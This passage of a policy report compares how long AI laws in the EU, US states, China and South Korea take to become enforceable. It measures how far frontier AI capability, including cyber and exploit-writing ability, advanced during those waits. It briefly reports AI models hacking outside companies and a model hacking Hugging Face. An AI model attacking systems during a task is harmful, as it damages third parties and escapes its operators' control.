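The CAC's consultations were also short. It took comments on each draft for about a month, while California's privacy agency held several rounds on its automated-decision rules. Comments on the 2023 draft may still have influenced the final text, which exempted research that companies do not offer to the public and dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months after it produced banned content. Unlike a US agency, the CAC did not have to answer objections in public, so outsiders cannot tell which comments it accepted or why.

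## What the cases share and where they differ

The delays for these rules range from the 33 days that China gave chatbot providers to the 2,250 days that Californians will have waited for rules on automated decisions. In the table, lags and slippage are in days, and "too early" marks duties that no authority could yet enforce on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Adopted | First start date set | Actual or current start date | Enforceable from | Lag to duty | Lag to enforceability | Slippage | First known enforcement step |
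|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original bans | 12 Jul 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | 2 Feb 2025 | 2 Aug 2026 | 205 | 751 | 0 | None |
| EU, general-purpose models | 12 Jul 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 2 Aug 2025 | 2 Aug 2026 | 386 | 751 | 0 | 24 Aug 2026 |
| EU, marking by new AI generators | 12 Jul 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2026 | 751 | 751 | 0 | None |
| EU, marking by older AI generators | 12 Jul 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 873 | 873 | 122 | None |
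| EU, high-risk systems, Annex III | 12 Jul 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | 2 Dec 2027 | 1,238 | 1,238 | 487 | Too early |
| EU, high-risk AI in products, Annex I | 12 Jul 2024 | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | 2 Aug 2028 | 1,482 | 1,482 | 366 | Too early |
| EU, bans added in 2026 | 24 Jul 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 131 | 131 | 0 | None |
| Colorado | 17 May 2024 | 1 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 21 Mar 2027 (estimate) | 959 | 1,038 | 334 | Too early |
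| California, automated decisions | 3 Nov 2020 | None (rules due 1 Jul 2022) | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 1,179 | Too early |
| US, AI diffusion rule | 15 Jan 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 15 May 2025 | Never in practice | 120 | None | 0 | None |
| South Korea | 21 Jan 2025 | 22 Jan 2026 | 22 Jan 2026 | 22 Jan 2026 | 366 | 366 | 0 | None |
| New York City | 11 Dec 2021 | 1 Jan 2023 | 1 Jan 2023 | 5 Jul 2023 | 386 | 571 | 0 | Review of 32 companies, by Jun 2025 |
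| California, SB 53 | 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 94 | 94 | 0 | Investigation of OpenAI, Aug 2026 |
| New York State, RAISE Act | 19 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | 378 | 378 | 0 | Too early |
| China, generative AI | 13 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 33 | 33 | 0 | Campaign, reported Jun 2025 |
| China, labelling | 14 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 171 | 171 | 0 | None |
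| China, Cybersecurity Law | 28 Oct 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 65 | 65 | 0 | None |

California's 2,250 days are counted from the vote that ordered the rules, not from the approval of the finished text. Colorado's enforceability date assumes that xAI asks for an injunction in January and that the court decides as quickly as the Minnesota court did. South Korea's date does not include the ministry's grace period, which ends 731 days after adoption at the earliest. The federal reporting rule for large training runs has no row in the table because the agency never finished it.

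### Where the time goes

Most of the delay was usually written into the original law. Even after the EU's postponement, the original calendar accounts for 61% of the wait for Annex III systems and 75% for Annex I systems. The figure is 60% for Colorado, measured to the estimated enforceability date, and 68% for New York City.

California's automated-decision rules differ because writing and approving them took 79% of the total delay. For the EU's original bans, the longest part of the delay came after companies had to comply but before any authority could enforce the bans. The delay for general-purpose models is split almost evenly between preparation and a year without penalties. South Korea's is split the same way if its grace period ends on the earliest possible date.

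Nine of the 17 duties have so far kept their planned start and enforcement dates. Legislators or agencies delayed the start of five. South Korea, New York City and the US export-control agency kept the start date but held back on enforcement.

The five duties that started late, or will start late, all had a first date more than 600 days after adoption (for California, this is the deadline for the rules). None of the 11 duties with a first date within 386 days of adoption has had its start postponed, although New York State's has yet to begin. Long waits may lead to postponements because they give opponents time to organise and governments time to change their minds. But legislators also give the hardest duties the most time, so the difficulty of the duties may be the cause instead. The EU's marking duty supports the second explanation. It was first due to start 751 days after adoption for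 all generators, and the EU postponed it only for older ones, which companies had to modify after release.

### Four explanations for the long delays

Missing standards and agency rules best explain the postponements. Four of the five postponed duties were waiting for one or the other, and the EU gave late standards as an official reason. Other supporting documents are still to come. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Some organisations that use Annex III systems will have to complete the template from December 2027.

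A missing text gives a government a reason to postpone a duty, but the government can still go ahead. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the clearest exception to the pattern of postponement, since they took effect after 33 days, long before the detailed guidance came out. General-purpose model providers in the EU and companies in South Korea also had to start complying when the relevant texts were barely finished.

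Delays may also depend on how many bodies have to act. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests 22 days after its powers began. The Act's high-risk rules depend on two standards organisations, the Commission and authorities in 27 member states, and the EU postponed those rules by at least a year. The Commission also has to consult the Act's advisory forum before writing its own technical rules, and the forum did not adopt its rules of procedure until 16 November 2026, 857 days after the Act's publication.

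California's automated-decision rules fit this explanation worst, because they have the longest lag in the table even though one agency wrote them and one office approved them. China's 2023 measures also fit it poorly, since seven government bodies issued them together. Whether the bodies can delay each other probably matters more than how many there are. But that does not explain California's lag either, because the agency did not have to wait for anyone else during most of the drafting.

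A duty should also start sooner if it requires little that companies don't already do. SB 53 fits this well, since the large developers were already publishing safety frameworks. The EU's marking duty for new generators, which started on time, may be another example. According to 高, the first list of signatories to the code on AI-generated content had more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI.

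New York's RAISE Act is the clearest exception, since its duties resemble SB 53's but its lag is four times as long. The EU's original bans don't fit well either, because most companies have no social scoring system to shut down, yet authorities had to wait 751 days before they could enforce the bans. How much a company has to change affects how much time it needs, but is a poor predictor of how much time the government needs.

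The two best-known postponed rules, Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules, both faced organised opposition. The EU's rules for general-purpose models fit this pattern least well, because they began to apply on the planned day even though the industry had asked for a delay. But the request came only a month before the start, when the EU had little time to amend the Act. In Colorado, the governor and the attorney general themselves wanted to change the law and had more than a year to do it. Opposition seems to delay a rule when someone with the power to move the date agrees with the opponents and has enough time to act.

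In the EU, South Korea and New York City, some duties applied long before anyone enforced them because of separate decisions about enforcement, not because of any of the four. A legislature can therefore start a duty quickly and still leave it without an effective enforcer.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The 17 rows come from 12 laws or sets of rules, and six of the rows come from the original AI Act. Those six share a legislature and an adoption date, so they are not independent evidence. One political decision in 2026 produced three of the five postponements.

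The laws are also in the table because they are prominent, and some, like Colorado's, became prominent because they were delayed. A state law that starts on time without a lawsuit attracts much less attention, so the table probably makes postponement look more common than it is among AI laws generally.

Five of the 17 duties have not yet begun: those of Colorado and New York State, California's automated-decision rules, and the EU's two sets of high-risk rules. Their lags could still grow, so the comparison includes their postponements to date but may understate their final delays.

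The cases exclude bills that never became law, such as California's SB 1047. If opponents tend to stop the most demanding bills before adoption, the laws that remain will have faced weaker opposition or already been softened to satisfy opponents. Opposition could then matter more than it appears to in the table. These cases are enough to reject a simple rule such as "more bodies always mean more delay", but too few to measure how many days each cause adds.

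### The GDPR kept its date

The Official Journal published the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on 4 May 2016, according to the 2026 act of the European Parliament and Council of the EU, and the law applied from 25 May 2018. That lag of 751 days is exactly what the AI Act originally set for most of its rules, so by this measure the EU's first timetable for AI was not unusual.

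The EU did not postpone the GDPR. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, so national data protection authorities already existed and could act from the first day. Fines did not always take long. Portugal's authority fined a hospital €400,000 on 17 July 2018, 53 days after the regulation began to apply, according to Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement*.

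Larger fines were rare at first. In the GDPR's first nine months or so, authorities in 11 countries imposed fines totalling about €56 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's *First overview on the implementation of the GDPR*. Most of that was France's €50 million fine on Google, imposed on 21 January 2019 in response to complaints that campaign groups had filed in the GDPR's first four days (European Data Protection Board, *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros*, 2019).

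Cases that crossed borders were slower. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment leads the investigation, and the other authorities concerned can object to its draft decision. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board decides. In the GDPR's first nine months, authorities began 45 of these procedures and finished six. The Board attributed this to differences between national procedures, thorough investigations and the need for cooperation. Most of the 17 authorities that answered its question about funding said they needed budget increases of 30% to 50%, and almost none got what they had asked for.

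Ireland's investigation of Twitter was the first case against a large technology company in which all the EU's authorities were consulted on a draft. Twitter reported the data breach behind the case on 8 January 2019, and the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* dates the final decision to 9 December 2020, 701 days later. The fine was €450,000 (Data Protection Commission, 2020). Ireland spent 500 of those days on its own work before the draft was ready, so coordination between countries was not the main cause of the delay.

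The EU has since adopted rules to speed up cross-border GDPR cases, with deadlines for investigations. The rules were published on 12 December 2025 (Pingen, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, 2026) and apply from 2 April 2027, 476 days later (MLex, *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law*, 2025).

This history is a reason not to judge the AI Office too early. Uuk reports that in November 2026 campaign groups called on EU leaders to follow the Office's information requests with evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market where needed. By early December, the Office's powers were about four months old, while France needed almost eight months to fine Google on complaints it had received at the very start of the GDPR. National authorities enforcing the high-risk rules are more likely to repeat the GDPR's problems, because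 many of these authorities are new and they will also have to deal with companies that operate in several countries.

### The medical device rules did not

The EU's medical device regulation is closer to the high-risk AI rules, since both set requirements for products and use outside certification bodies. The Official Journal published it on 5 May 2017, with a start date of 26 May 2020. The EU then postponed the start by a year, which made the lag between publication and start 1,482 days. The AI Act's rules for Annex I products now have the same lag.

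The official reason for that first postponement was the pandemic. According to the European Commission's *Medical Devices Regulation* (2020), the delay allowed governments, hospitals and companies to concentrate on fighting the coronavirus. The EU gave the same reason in January 2022 for extending the transition for diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation.

In 2023, the backlog at certification bodies became the official reason for delay. Devices approved under the old rules could stay on sale until 26 May 2024, by which time their makers needed a certificate under the new rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) reported that 36 certification bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and the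 deadline. Hospitals could have run short of devices, so the Commission proposed extending the transition to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for the rest. The final act, in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/607* (2023), also cites manufacturers' lack of readiness, especially among smaller ones.

The 2023 medical device extension took 73 days from proposal to publication, so dates could be changed quickly, at least when the alternative was a shortage of medical devices. The Digital Omnibus took 247 days. About 11 weeks of that came after the negotiators had reached a deal, even though A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the later changes to the text as mainly technical. The 2023 extension was meant only for safe devices whose makers had already taken steps towards the new rules, while the Digital Omnibus gave companies extra time whether or not they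 had prepared.

Extra time did not settle the argument over what the rules should say. In 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules themselves, partly because of uncertainty for companies and delays in getting devices to patients, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the European Union. Colorado also postponed its law and then rewrote it, though before anyone had to comply.

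The medical device rules also give a rough idea of how long certification bodies may need for AI. Approving a body under those rules took 842 days on average, according to December 2021 data in the European Commission's proposal. The AI Act's rules on certification bodies began to apply on 2 August 2025. A body that applied that day and waited 842 days would be approved on 22 November 2027, ten days before the Annex III duties start, and only then could it begin certifying products. Under the original timetable, its approval would have come 477 days after the duties started. Approval under the AI Act may be quicker, and among Annex III systems only biometric ones may need an outside certifier. But by mid-2026 many member states had not decided who would approve these bodies, so some bodies could not have applied on the first day.

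## How far frontier AI moves while rules wait

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable 751 days after publication. In that time, 13 successive AI models set new records on a broad index of AI ability. A delay counted in days doesn't show this progress. Researchers can estimate it from the time between record-setting models, how quickly models progress to longer tasks, or how far an unusual model is ahead of the earlier trend.

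### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because the best models come close to full marks within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method relies on models that have taken several of the same benchmark tests. Suppose models that score 90% on one maths test usually score only 20% on another. The second test must be harder, so a good result on it is stronger evidence of ability. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score based on its ability. It estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulty of all the tests together, and scores only models with results on at least four tests.

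Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Old scores can shift slightly when new results are added, because all scores are estimated together.

### A new record about every two months

The current series of records begins with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

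| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Gain (points) | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | Start of series | Start of series |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
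| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The 12 intervals total 635 days, with a mean of 53 days and a median of 52. Records used to last much longer. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

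Three of the 12 gains are smaller than one point, well within the margin of error. The 90% range is 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be the better model. A stricter count includes a model only if it beats the last counted one by at least one point. Ten models qualify, with a mean interval of 65 days and a median of 56. With a two-point minimum, eight models qualify, with a mean of 84 days and a median of 96.

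Although even a two-point gain can be partly noise, the whole series rose by almost 26 points, far more than measurement error could explain. It is fair to conclude that a clearly better model has arrived every two to three months.

Epoch AI's trend line for the reasoning models rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the leading models before them. The exact start of the faster period is uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the start in April 2024, five months before o1-mini was released.

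No model beat Claude Fable 5 between June and mid-August 2026, though Claude Opus 5 came within a point. New models then began setting records again. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 took the top score on a competing index on 1 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched it the following week. Globaia, a website that charts the ECI, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points in November. The trend line from September predicted about 168 for that month, with a 90% range up to roughly 174.

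The November score may therefore be the start of a faster climb or just a high reading on the old trend. It also comes from a later version of the index, so subtracting the September scores from it is risky. Globaia's chart starts with GPT-4 at 122 points, but that model scores 126 in the September data.

### Gains measured during each wait

The same scores show how much the best available model improved between a rule's adoption and the day it began to apply or became enforceable. These periods had all ended by August 2026, so they require no forecast.

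| Wait | Days | Best ECI at adoption | Best ECI at the end | Gain | New records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI, to duty | 33 | 126.2 | 126.2 | 0 | 0 |
| California, SB 53, to duty | 94 | 150.0 | 155.1 | 5.1 | 3 |
| China, labelling, to duty | 171 | 142.7 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 4 |
| EU, original bans, to duty | 205 | 130.0 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 2 |
| South Korea, to duty | 366 | 142.7 | 155.1 | 12.4 | 7 |
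| EU, general-purpose models, to enforceability | 751 | 130.0 | 162.5 | 32.5 | 13 |

No model set a record during China's 33-day lag, partly because the lag was short and partly because it fell within GPT-4's long period at the top. California's lag was also short, at 94 days, but three models set records during it, one by only 0.3 points.

The best score rose by almost the same amount during the EU's 205-day wait as during South Korea's 366-day wait. The first reasoning models arrived during the EU's wait and brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). A legislature that assumes average progress when it picks a start date can therefore greatly misjudge how much AI will improve before that date.

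The gain of 32.5 points over 751 days is more than one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At 14 points a year, the expected gain would have been about 29 points.

### Doubling times

Index points are hard to picture, so many researchers prefer to measure AI capability in working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), from the AI-testing non-profit METR, introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

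METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's chance of success is 50%.

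The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

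Time horizons have grown exponentially, so the natural summary is a doubling time. METR's revised estimates give 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A lag then converts into progress as follows:

growth factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Companies have a 94-day wait before SB 53 applies. If the length of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 131 days, those tasks become about 1.6 times as long during the wait (2^(94/131) ≈ 1.6).

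| Trend | Doubling time | 94 days (SB 53) | 366 days (South Korea) | 751 days (EU, general-purpose models) | 1,238 days (EU, Annex III) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.4 | 3.6 | 14 | 80 |
| Software tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.6 | 6.9 | 53 | 700 |
| Software tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 | 17 | 350 | More than 15,000 |
| Cyber tasks, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 1.6 | 5.9 | 38 | 400 |

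A 53-fold increase would raise the longest task models can manage from ten minutes to almost nine hours of a person's work, and a 700-fold increase would raise it to nearly three working weeks.

The ECI suggests a pace similar to the 131-day estimate. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that comes to one doubling every 130 days. The agreement is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because both measures rely heavily on technical tasks and cover many of the same models.

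### Measured and extrapolated growth

The growth factors in the table are calculated from a trend, and small errors in the doubling time have large effects over a long wait. METR's uncertainty range for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days. That range gives growth factors of 25 to 130 for the 751-day wait, about 200 to 3,000 for the 1,238-day wait, and only 1.5 to 1.8 for SB 53.

The result also depends on the choice of test tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days before it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated a smaller set of models. Using that older estimate would change the 53 to 23.

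Past data offers a rough check on the formula. METR's revised estimates put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase in 986 days, while the formula with a 131-day doubling time gives about 184-fold. The formula thus overestimates growth by a factor of two over a period shorter than the EU's wait for the Annex III rules. Its order of magnitude is probably right, but arguments shouldn't rely heavily on the exact multiple.

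Almost half of the calculation for the Annex III rules is a forecast. The longest time horizon on Globaia's chart of METR's data is roughly 17 hours, from April 2026, 634 days after the AI Act was published. The remaining 604 days, until December 2027, are extrapolated. If the time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would exceed 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, by then.

Even the starting point of that forecast is doubtful, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those, and the times for the rest are estimates. The strongest models now succeed on most of the tasks, so the results depend more on how the analysts fit the curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a single modelling mistake lowered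 recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR warns in the title of a later report that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same difficulty with cyber tasks. Its measure is stricter, since a model must succeed 80% of the time and can process only limited text per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over 751 days, task length would grow about eightfold at the earlier rate and 38-fold at the later one.

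Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI had just six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six on every attempt, so the results can't show how much longer a task it could have handled.

### Seven months ahead of trend

A steady trend also hides sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities had worried European officials. Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, or writing code that takes advantage of a known software flaw. It then compared Mythos Preview's score with a line fitted to scores since early 2025.

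Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, 117 days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. On the earlier trend, a model that good at writing exploits would have arrived around early November, three months after the powers began. The low end of Epoch AI's range would put the expected arrival in July, shortly before the powers began, so the jump in capability may have reduced the regulator's head start by less than the central estimate suggests.

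The evidence for a jump in models' ability to find software flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious new vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's software security programme included up to $100 million in model credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that specialists and other AI tools had already checked heavily.

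Whether Mythos Preview was a jump in general ability is also disputed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which the model scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. The estimated pace of progress is 1.9 times the earlier pace if the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it starts with Opus 4.6.

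*Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, reports that the technologist Ramez Naam compared the model with other companies' models and concluded that Anthropic had mostly caught up with OpenAI, though it adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted the analysis. The public ECI supports Naam's conclusion to some extent. GPT-5.5 Pro was less than two points above the trend line in April, and Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on it in June. General ability across the industry seems to have stayed close to its trend while one dangerous ability moved well ahead. A lawmaker watching only the general index would have missed that advance.

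Later models make it less likely that Mythos Preview was an isolated case. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier cyber trend, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may have seen older flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested Astra on flaws from the previous three months.

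Restricted access doesn't contain such abilities for long. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that anyone can download, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Of the 17 duties compared in the previous section, 11 take more than seven months after adoption to become enforceable. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a hacking ability that was new and restricted when one of these duties was adopted could be freely available before anyone can enforce the duty.

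### Points are not units of risk

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that nobody has a proper scale for AI ability. One more point on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even occasional success would be transformative, and a higher success rate would add comparatively little.

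Given this objection, a model that can complete tasks 53 times as long should not be considered 53 times as capable, let alone 53 times as dangerous. Epoch AI similarly warns that ECI points may not move in step with the things people care about.

Lewis's argument weakens the count of record-setting models less because the count depends only on ranking, and Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is usually better. The stricter counts use points, but only to remove near ties. The argument therefore doesn't undermine the finding that several better models arrived during most of the waits.

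The objection also doesn't imply that the scores overstate the risk. Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph can hide a huge jump in practical impact. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A model that completes 30 steps scores almost as well as one that completes all 32, but only the second takes over the network.

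### Tests that resemble the training

Developers train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, especially programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on these tests may exaggerate progress elsewhere. Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration and found it in the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, but not in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

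METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's original research, and they scored substantially lower in later work that judged the quality of the whole output.

Converting days of delay into AI progress therefore works much better for some rules than for others. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models cover the companies whose models set the records, and they deal with risks such as cyberattacks, where the tests are directly relevant. Many of the hiring and credit-scoring systems under the EU's Annex III rules probably don't use the newest models, and none of the tests measures whether a program treats job applicants fairly. The 700-fold figure is a poor guide to how much hiring software will have changed by December 2027.

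### Abilities that exist before release

Developers also have an ability before it shows up in public scores. Mythos Preview does not appear in Epoch AI's public list of record-setters, and the first Anthropic model in the current series is Claude Fable 5, released 63 days after Mythos Preview reached its selected users. An ability can also improve without a new release. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that, in three of ten attempts, completed a simulated attack no model had finished before.

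Public data gives the right growth rates but late dates if the time between internal use and public release stays constant. If developers hold models back for longer, it also understates the growth. Some evidence suggests that progress inside Anthropic has been faster than the public trend. METR examined Anthropic's released and unreleased models between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since.

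That estimate covers a single company, and including other developers' models reduces the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4. Anthropic also withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check METR's overall conclusions. Still, delayed release can only make public scores understate what developers already had on a given date. For the same reason, the gains measured during each wait are more likely to be too small than too large, at least for the waits that ended in 2026.

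SB 53's quarterly risk summaries for internally used models partly address this problem, but at the recent pace, one or two new models would set public records between summaries.

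## Whether the delay does harm, and what shortens it

A long wait before a law applies can do more harm when the product it regulates changes quickly, as AI does. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for technology that develops faster than governments can regulate it, according to ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). In Marchant's account, old rules continue to govern technologies they no longer fit, and some new problems have no rules. Governments can respond by slowing the technology or speeding up the law. Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* collects ideas such as codes of conduct and principles-based regulation, which sets broad aims instead of detailed rules.

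The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore advised making early decisions that are easy to reverse. Ziosi and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma": acting early can lock in ineffective policies, but waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks.

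Both ideas are mainly about when to make a rule, but once a rule is adopted, the legislature has already decided that it knows enough to act. Companies keep building and selling products before the rule applies, so the products become harder to change, as Collingridge feared. Lawmakers learn more about the harms during this period only if somebody collects the evidence.

### The case for waiting

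The American Academy of Actuaries explains that regulators often hold back because they need time to understand a new technology, and because a premature rule may be too strict or too lax. Their effort is also wasted if the technology fails. That is unlikely for chatbots and hiring software, which people already use widely, but rules for them could still be badly designed.

In California, waiting for more information helped shape the eventual law. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53, in September 2024, he asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to the California State Assembly. He then convened experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight members of Congress from California had intervened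 against SB 1047, so a lack of evidence was probably not the only reason for the veto.

In September 2026, after AI models had hacked outside companies, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include independent safety testing and the ability to shut models down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 1047 had contained versions of both. California knew more about the risks by then, but it had learned much of this from the incidents that stricter rules were meant to prevent.

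Applying a rule can teach lawmakers more than postponing it. From February 2025, the AI Act required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, experience showed that such a strict duty did not suit every company. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's learning. They had to follow the stricter version for almost 18 months, but training staff is fairly cheap and rarely a complete waste. Colorado's lawmakers had no such experience when they abolished impact assessments.

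Waiting makes compliance cheaper when standards are missing. This is the best argument for delay, though it hardly applies to simpler duties such as keeping records.

The argument from legal certainty is weaker. A company can plan around a distant date if it trusts the date, but the EU changed the date for Annex III systems only nine days before it arrived. A delay can also spare companies the cost of complying with a rule that lawmakers later repeal, as it did in Colorado. But if legislatures usually reopen rules before they take effect, companies have less reason to prepare for the next one.

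### Unpunished conduct and lasting exemptions

The most obvious harm is that people and companies can do what the law will later forbid, or break a duty that nobody can enforce yet. This harm is hard to measure, partly because the postponed duties would have produced much of the evidence. Nobody can count the applicants whom a biased program rejected if the employer never had to test it or keep records.

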